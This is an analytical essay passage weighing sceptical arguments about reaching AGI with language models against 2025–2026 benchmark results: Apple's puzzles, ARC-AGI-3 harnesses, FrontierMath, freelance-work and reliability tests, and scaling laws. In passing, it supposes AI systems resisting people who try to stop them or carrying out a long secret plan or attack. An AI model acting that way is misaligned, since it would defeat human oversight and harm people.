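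In the debate, Adam Brown replied that simple training rules can produce complicated abilities, as evolution did with the single rule of leaving more offspring. He pointed to models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and to research that found internal pathways for arithmetic that nobody had programmed. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn. A large enough neural network can in principle represent a world model, so LeCun's claim has to be that a network can't learn one from a feasible amount of text. That is a claim about how much text is needed, and people have misjudged such limits before. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model, but GPT-3 could soon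 do such sums.

Developers now also train their models on images and sound, so "text only" no longer describes the systems LeCun criticises. His objection to them must rest on the architecture, and his evidence for it is mostly about physical skills. At Davos in January 2026, he pointed to the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). These gaps suggest that current systems don't meet any definition of AGI that includes physical understanding, though a machine could be dangerous without these skills.

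LeCun also says that language models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. This seems too strong. An agent can write out a plan, run the first command and change the plan when the result is not what it expected. It may plan badly or inefficiently, especially in the physical world, but that is a matter of degree. The Decoder reports that LeCun sees no existential threat from language models because they can't truly plan. That reassurance would not extend to the machines AMI Labs will have built if it succeeds, because they would be able to plan.

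### Goals, feedback and continual learning

Richard Sutton, who won a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models learn the wrong thing in the wrong way. In his view, an intelligent agent has a goal, which makes some actions better than others, and it keeps learning for as long as it exists by acting, observing the results and adjusting. A language model does none of this while it is being trained to predict text. It learns what a person would write next, but not what would happen if someone acted on the words.

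Sutton's criticism carries weight partly because many people who expect language models to reach AGI cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) in support. The essay argues that general methods which exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge, and Guerzhoy calls it a famous precursor of the research on scaling laws. Sutton would say that people who cite it in support of language models have misread it, because a model trained to copy human writing depends on human knowledge more than almost any earlier system.

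Reinforcement learning resolves much of this objection. When a model attempts a mathematics problem and a program checks the answer, the score gives the model a goal in exactly Sutton's sense, and the feedback doesn't depend on what a person would have written. Starting with imitation is also sensible. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and the model gets a reward only at the end. A model that chooses at random between two options at each step succeeds about once in a million attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. If imitation has taught it to choose correctly 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 12% of attempts, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

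The feedback still covers only a narrow range of tasks. Developers can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but they have no comparable check for whether a hospital reorganisation will work. They can use people or other models to judge such tasks, but the system then learns what the judges approve of, which brings back much of what Sutton objected to.

His point about continual learning is the hardest to answer. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so a mistake it makes afterward doesn't change how it works. Memory systems can save notes and feed them back to the model. This works well for facts, such as a customer's name or why last week's approach failed, but less well for skills, much as a pianist can't learn to play a piece just by keeping perfect notes on every practice session.

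Individual models do not learn continually, but companies can use the experience of old models to train new ones. The developer's operation as a whole therefore keeps learning, and it can combine experience from millions of conversations, which no person could. That may be enough for many jobs. It is less helpful to an office that wants an assistant to learn its own filing system by the end of the month, because the next model may arrive later than that and the developer may have no right to train on the office's documents.

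So the systems of 2025 and 2026 meet Sutton's objection about goals for tasks with checkable results, and they partly meet his objection about feedback. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with Sutton that continual learning is among the things still missing. It remains unclear whether continual learning requires the fresh start that Sutton wants or can be added to language models.

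### Unfamiliar problems and explicit symbols

Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are good at cases resembling their training data but unreliable under distribution shift, when they meet cases that differ from that data. He calls this the "core" weakness of neural networks in *Game over. AGI is not imminent*, and cites a June 2025 paper from Apple as confirmation that models trained to reason step by step still have it. His other evidence there is weaker, because GPT-5's late arrival and a well-known researcher's estimate that AGI is a decade away are reasons to doubt the industry's timetable but don't show how neural networks deal with unfamiliar cases.

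Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* gives the Monty Hall problem as an example. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door. But if the host opened a door at random and happened to miss the prize, switching makes no difference. Language models were trained on many copies of the standard puzzle and tend to give the standard answer to altered versions too. Developers fix particular failures when they find them, but the book compares this to whack-a-mole because even the fixed prompts fail again after small changes.

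Such repairs may be more useful than the comparison suggests. If a thousand kinds of problem make up 90% of the work people want done, a developer can fix a model's failures on them one by one and have a very valuable product. But if the remaining 10% consists of a million kinds, the developer will never get to most of them this way. An AGI by the stricter definitions would have to handle those too, as would a system that had to deal with whatever people did to stop it.

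Marcus wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols. A symbolic rule contains variables and applies to anything substituted for them. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, for example, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of their sums. A pocket calculator gets them all right because it applies the same rule for carrying digits to any numbers. Marcus claims that a network without such rules will only approximate them and will fail on cases beyond its training examples. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning have argued instead that symbols can emerge within neural networks, so no hybrid is necessary.

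Today's language models often write a short program for a calculation and have ordinary software run it. Some also write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Marcus can fairly cite both as support, because the interpreter that runs the program and the checker that accepts the proof are symbolic systems of the kind he recommended, and they are reliable where the network is not. Any prediction that bigger networks alone would make such tools unnecessary was wrong, or at least premature.

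But the tools also undermine Marcus's pessimistic conclusion. Developers added symbols without abandoning language models, by giving the model access to existing software. The model learned how to use that software from examples and rewards, without hand-written rules about which program suits which problem. If hybrid systems are the way to AGI, as Marcus thinks, then the companies he criticises are already building them, although he might reply that a tool the network can call is much less than the deep integration he has in mind.

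Distribution shift also remains a problem when a network uses symbolic tools, because the network must still translate the problem into symbols. A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement the model wrote, but not that this statement is what the mathematician meant. Similarly, a model that misreads the altered Monty Hall problem can write a flawless program for the original one. Symbolic tools protect each step after the translation, but an unfamiliar problem is most likely to go wrong in the translation itself.

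### A proof that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

Other critics claim to have proved mathematically that machine learning can't produce AGI. The best-known attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about human behaviour and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Each item in her data pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. For each situation, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a human might display, out of a set *B* of all possible behaviours.

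Dr Ingenia has to find a program, no larger than some limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *A*(*s*) is what the program does in situation *s*, *n* measures how complex the situations are, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem states that the problem is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough.

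They prove it by contradiction, using a puzzle that computer scientists consider intractable. The puzzle supplies pairs of inputs and outputs and a promise that one of two things is true: either a small, efficient program predicts every output perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on these pairs and test the resulting program on new ones. The first case would be true if the program scored above chance, and otherwise the second would be. A fast method for learning human behaviour would therefore solve an intractable puzzle, so no such method exists. They conclude that any AI built in the near future is at best a "decoy" that looks human only to someone who doesn't test it hard enough.

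Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the flaw in this argument. The pairs in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that cryptographers design to be unlearnable. Human behaviour, however, is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey the rules of grammar. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well without being able to solve the puzzle, which removes the contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues proved only that no method can efficiently learn *every* pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

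Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it worked, would also rule out things machines can already do. The mathematics doesn't refer to humans, so one can replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The proof would then establish that machines can't learn to classify those photographs, although they have done so for years. It would even establish that a machine can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

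One possible repair to the proof is to say that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy answers that people carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, and that seeing the intermediate steps may make the algorithms much easier to learn. He claims only that nobody has proved AGI unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable. Until someone describes human behaviour precisely enough for a theorem, the proof gives no reason to reject premise 1.

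In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, our existence would be either an extremely unlikely accident or a sign that a widely held assumption of computer science is false. This is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level intelligence. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not produce human intelligence by learning from a record of human behaviour.

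### Proofs that false outputs are unavoidable

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no language model can avoid hallucinations entirely. Their main idea is a diagonal argument, a standard method in the theory of computation. They numbered all possible models and all questions, then defined the right answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If each model appears on the list infinitely often, each gets infinitely many wrong.

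Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the proof but deny that it has practical consequences. A model that errs only on questions more than a million characters long gives infinitely many wrong answers, but almost nobody would see one. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be as small as we like. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could collect enough data, so, like the theorem by Xu and colleagues, it doesn't predict how often real models will hallucinate. It does mean that we should attribute a real model's hallucinations to its data or training rather than to a theoretical limit on all computers.

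Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more practical explanation. They compare writing a true statement with the easier job of recognising one. Suppose we use a language model as a judge, so that it calls a statement valid if it gives the statement a high enough probability. If it often misjudges statements, it must also produce false ones:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

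*V* is the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors, so |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the data, and it is usually small after the text-prediction stage. For birthdays, |*V*|/|*E*| is also small, because each has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the text-prediction stage.

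The theorem by Kalai and colleagues would apply equally to a model that wrote whole pages at once instead of one fragment at a time. They also note that people speak one word at a time. If they are right, abandoning autoregressive models, as LeCun proposes, would not prevent this kind of error.

A model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know", but developers have done little to encourage this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average. If tests deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and a model would score better by answering "I don't know" whenever its guess was less than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring in this way, which depends more on persuading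 people to change their habits than on solving a mathematical problem.

The definition of hallucination in these proofs can also be strange. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala in which a fact is any statement that could appear in the kind of documents the model learns from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if that statement is a correct proof of a new theorem.

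Even if some errors are unavoidable, a model's usefulness depends mainly on how hard they are to find. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a difficult theorem on each attempt, and a checker recognises a correct proof at once. After 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is over 99%. The same error rate would make the model worthless as a doctor if nobody checked its diagnoses. The proofs that some errors are unavoidable are therefore a reason to want checkers and honest expressions of doubt, but they don't set an upper limit on what a system with both could achieve.

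### Language models alone and the wider research programme

The claim that language models can't become AGI can mean two things. The first is that a network trained only to predict text will never be generally intelligent. Very few people now defend such a network as a complete route to AGI, since every leading developer adds reinforcement learning, and most add images, tools and some form of memory. The second is that the whole research programme will fail, whatever its researchers add to language models over the next few years. This second claim contradicts premise 1 and is much harder to show.

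Marcus's argument succeeds mainly against language models alone. Companies now combine them with tools that manipulate symbols, so he can be right about the limits of the network but wrong about what the companies can build. Sutton's argument also began as a criticism of language models, but it applies to the companies' whole programme, which so far lacks continual learning. LeCun's argument about the physical world is the most ambitious, because he thinks developers need to replace language models as the foundation, not just add to them. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of sceptical arguments depend on whether a network can learn some ability from a feasible amount of data. If so, logic alone won't settle the dispute, and the answer may differ from one ability to the next.

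Demis Hassabis takes a position between them. At Davos he said that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, though not with models built exactly like today's. Kahn reports that Hassabis expects perhaps "one or two more breakthroughs" will be needed. The candidates he listed were continual learning, learning from a few examples, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Also at Davos, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years.

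Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Hassabis requires an AGI to have every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. In his view, it would have to come up with important conjectures itself, which is much harder than proving other people's. Amodei's predictions could therefore come true without any system meeting Hassabis's definition of AGI.

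Hassabis accepts most of the critics' complaints and still expects AGI in five to ten years. He runs one of the companies that would have to make the breakthroughs, so he has reasons to think them achievable and to say so. LeCun also has a financial interest, because he is raising money for his alternative. If the missing abilities can be added to language models, as step-by-step reasoning was, Hassabis's timeline is a reasonable guess. If LeCun is right that they require a new foundation, the money and experience invested in language models may be of limited help, and nobody has a good basis for saying how long the replacement would take.

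## What tests of new problems and real work have shown

Marcus, LeCun and Sutton disagree about what language models lack, but all three would expect systems built on these models to do much worse on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones. Ordinary exams test this poorly because the training data may contain the questions. Since 2025, researchers have therefore relied more on puzzles they can make harder at will, games they keep secret, unsolved mathematics and paid work. AI systems have improved at the games and the mathematics far faster than the critics expected, but they still fail at paid work most of the time.

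### Apple's puzzle study

The critics' favourite experiment is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involve swapping coloured checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move.

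Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size. On easy puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, which varied between models, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. For two of the puzzles, the researchers then put a correct algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. It still failed at about the same size, which is surprising because carrying out an algorithm should be much easier than devising one.

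Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His best point is that some of the river puzzles were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three, so the models got zero for failing to find one.

Lawsen also blames limits on output length. A Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. At ten word fragments per move, a limit of 64,000 fragments is enough for about 12 disks. One model's output ended early with a note that the pattern continued. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models usually wrote a correct one.

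This reply explains only part of the collapse. Most models failed before nine disks, well short of the length limit, as Lawsen acknowledges. He thinks they stopped too early, but he ran too few trials to be confident. The program he asked for is also in many textbooks, so writing it shows that a model can reproduce a known solution, but not that it could have found one. The river puzzle with three pairs can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed after about four, though it could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web. If they are right, this failure is an example of the weakness Marcus describes.

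Ordinary slips may account for much of the rest. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never corrects itself solves the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve. Its accuracy per move is the same at every size, even though a graph of its success rate seems to show a sudden loss of ability. But a constant error rate poorly explains why Claude's first error came before move 50 with twelve disks and only after move 100 with ten.

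An agent that can run programs would avoid these slips, but Shojaee and colleagues did not let the models run any. Their results are good evidence of what the models of early 2025 could do unaided, and only weak evidence of a limit on the systems companies have built since.

### What an ARC-AGI task asks

The first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of learning efficiency, appeared in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one task. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

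The foundation also runs competitions for outside teams. The winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winner scored 91.25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached 90.4% in July. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) traces much of the earlier progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a program for one puzzle, gets feedback on how well it works and improves it. Some teams applied the same idea to very small neural networks, with seven million parameters.

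Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on them. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours, wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches the colour code the puzzles use.

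ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player must discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which it deliberately made different from the public ones.

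The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it. The foundation considered only games that met this threshold, and a typical person would not complete them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on winning. If the human benchmark for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matched the human benchmark on the first level but finished no others would score 6.7%. The best model at launch averaged 0.5%, so in nearly every game it either failed the easy first level or took far more actions than the benchmark to finish it.

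Scores then rose very quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the July results, and Faisal gives the December results.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Same software for all | Maker's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
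| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two of them. The Standard harness is the same for every company. It doesn't preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves, so the model has to rely on the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and condenses older parts of a long conversation instead of losing them.

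The Standard harness discards a model's reasoning after each move, except what the model wrote in its notes. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapter, for about $19,000. With the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, so memory between moves mattered more than how much it reasoned before each one.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two figures come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage made this comparison. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With the adapter, the nearest comparison is a rise from 38.3% to 99.9%. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself and published it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The improvement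 is very large in both comparisons.

The Standard harness gives a fairer score for ranking companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that an AGI should be able to win with the Standard harness.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the test. In early experiments, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Most of the skill had come from the people who wrote the harness, which is the reason for excluding such software.

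With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even a machine that could win would need far more exploration than a person.

Astra also kept its notes in a compact algebraic shorthand it made up as it played, with symbols for objects, rules and plans. Nobody built these symbols into Astra. This fits LeCun and Browning's view that networks can develop their own symbols better than it fits Marcus's view.

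These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't cope with anything new. The remaining doubt is how new the games were. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, so the company could have trained the model on similar games. According to The Decoder, Guanghan Ning checked this with his private collection of puzzle games, called Witness. Opus 5 improved much less on these than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when one game combined rules in an unusual way.

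If Astra did as well in a similar check using games from an unrelated source, the case that it generalises would be strong. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize plans to launch a new test in early 2027 that will require inventing ideas.

### FrontierMath and the open problems

FrontierMath, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, is a collection of difficult mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tier 4, the hardest part, contains problems that could take a specialist weeks to solve. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems in a set that Epoch corrected in June 2026. Epoch has since declared the tier saturated, meaning that the best models now find it so easy that their scores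 no longer show which is better.

The authors of these problems already knew the answers. In 2026, AI developers also claimed to have solved problems that nobody had:

- OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This concerns networks of points and lines in which no single line holds two parts together. It states that one can always choose a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice.
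- OpenAI also announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, for the case in which an outside force acts on the fluid.
- The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced what he and Anthropic present as a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis.

As of December 2026, only the FrontierMath result has a clear outside check, because Epoch holds the answers. The three claims about open problems should count as unverified for now. OpenAI's claims come from its own announcements. Faisal passes on the ARC Prize team's praise for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results but cites no independent review of either. Famous proofs often need repair. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer found a gap within months, and closing it took about a year.

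If specialists confirm even one of these proofs, nobody can claim that the model copied it from its training data. But mathematics is close to the best case for these systems because it provides exact feedback, which most paid work lacks.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid remote work AI can do, using 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelance professionals. One was for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another was for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. That comes to about 25 hours and $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they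 judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best result therefore rose from 6 projects to 38. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives Fable 5's result as 16.1%, a difference of about one project.

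With 240 projects, chance could move the newer figure by about five percentage points either way, so luck can't explain the increase. A better set-up explains some of it. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work until it passed review. Fable 5 could also spend $150 per project instead of the default $50.

Fable 5 still failed on about 84% of the projects, and some failures were hard to spot. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that human judges passed. Anyone who relies on such judges, or on a quick look at the results, will overestimate these systems.

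Models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, so these results are hard to summarise as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Models fail at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. Pinker's question "smarter at what?" is about this unevenness.

Even a score near 100% would not show that AI could replace the freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. An architect also has to find out what the client wants, notice that the budget won't cover it and negotiate with the builder.

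Results for written work look better. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks. They found steady improvement across most kinds of task and little sign of sudden leaps in a few. This supports Alexander's expectation that abilities will rise together. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so they could not have found an ability that stays at zero.

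### How accuracy can rise while consistency lags

Suppose an older agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its accuracy is 50%, but its users soon learn which tasks to give it. A newer agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. It is more accurate, but nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail. If both agents try each task five times, the older one gets all five right on 50% of tasks and the newer one on 33%.

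*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this by averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The older agent in the example scores 1 and the newer one scores 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues, who include the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models released over about two years, running each model five times on every task. One set of tasks simulated customer service for an airline, and the other required web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years. Overall reliability, which includes consistency between attempts, how well agents handle rephrased instructions and how accurately they predict their own success, improved moderately in customer service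 and barely at all on the other set. All the models still had inconsistent results when they repeated a task, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The researchers suggest that large models vary more between attempts because they have more ways to approach a task.

Some kinds of reliability did improve. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, and they broke the customer-service rules less often. The evidence is narrow, because it comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 usable tasks. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and others of its generation, so the results don't establish that Astra is equally inconsistent.

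Like hallucinations, inconsistency matters less when someone can check the results. A programmer can test five attempts and keep one that works, but an airline can't do that with refunds its agent has already issued. Among dangerous uses, inconsistency would hinder a system that had to carry out a long secret plan without a mistake more than one that could attack the same computer a thousand times and needed to succeed only once.

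### Scoring the predictions

Both sides have made predictions that turned out wrong. Pinker's guesses about GPT-3's successors are the sceptics' best-known failures. On the other side, Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored only 57% on the psychometric definition of AGI.

| Made in | By | Prediction | Result by December 2026 |
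|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pinker | Larger models will still fail to count the trophies | Wrong |
| 2022 | Marcus | AI will pass fewer than three of his five tests by the end of 2029 | Not yet due |
| 2023 | Pinker | Progress will not be exponential | Depends on the measure, but models now solve his example |
| 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Wrong |
| January 2025 | Marcus | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
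| March 2025 | Amodei | AI writes 90% of code within six months | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Before March 2026 | ARC Prize | Machines will need many more actions than people | Wrong by September |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Models do all the work of software developers within a year | Due in January 2027 |

These forecasts are not a fair sample, because people remember the predictions that embarrass their opponents. A fair comparison would need every forecast each person made, with its probability. Still, sceptics have mostly underestimated how soon models would solve clearly defined problems, while optimists have mostly overestimated how soon that would let AI take over whole jobs. In 2016, for instance, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still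 train them.

A failed prediction does more damage to an argument that strongly implied it. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of failing a test under one theory and a 50% chance under its rival. If the model passes, the odds in favour of the first theory fall to a fifth of what they were. If the chance of failure under the first theory had been only 60%, the odds would fall to four-fifths of what they were.

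Pinker's failed guesses hardly affect his theory of intelligence, which implied almost nothing about whether the next model could count trophies. Failed predictions would count more against Marcus's theory, because it implies that neural networks will fail on unfamiliar problems. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against that claim, unless training on similar games explains it.

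Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* was partly right about what bigger networks could achieve by themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the language models of March 2026 do poorly on the original ARC-AGI puzzles if they can't reason step by step before answering. But Marcus was wrong to expect this limit to hold the industry back for long.

A missed date similarly weakens the other side's credibility. Musk's failed forecast is evidence against his way of estimating dates, but only weak evidence that AGI will never arrive. The evidence against a forecaster's method grows if the forecaster keeps moving the date back by a year without changing the method. A critic who responds to every test AI passes by proposing a harder one has the same problem, unless the critic said in advance what passing would show.

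Marcus has set five tests for AI in 2029, and his prediction fails if AI passes any three. The tests are to understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert, and turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a program can check. The proof test already looks within reach, but the cooking test doesn't.

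## What more computing power buys, and how far trends can be extended

With the same software for every model, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in December. Nobody can extend that trend far, because the scale stops at 100%. Forecasters trying to predict when AI will reach general intelligence therefore prefer measures without a ceiling, mainly how far a model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power and how quickly the tasks that models can complete get longer.

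### Scaling laws

A language model has a low prediction error, or loss, if it gives high probabilities to the fragments that actually come next. Some of this error is unavoidable, since nobody can always guess how a sentence will continue. A scaling law describes how the rest of the error shrinks as developers add computing power, data or parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

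L(*C*) = L∞ + *A*/*C*ᵅ

Here *C* is the computing power, L∞ is the error's lower limit, *A* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the error approaches that limit. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the exponent for computing power at about 0.054.

With an exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power divides the error above the floor by 10^0.05, or 1.12, a cut of 11%. Halving that error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power, which is what critics mean by diminishing returns. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord called this "a pretty bad scaling relationship". His essay *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, points out that companies usually plot such results on a logarithmic axis, which makes progress look like a steady straight line even though each step along the axis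 multiplies the computing power required.

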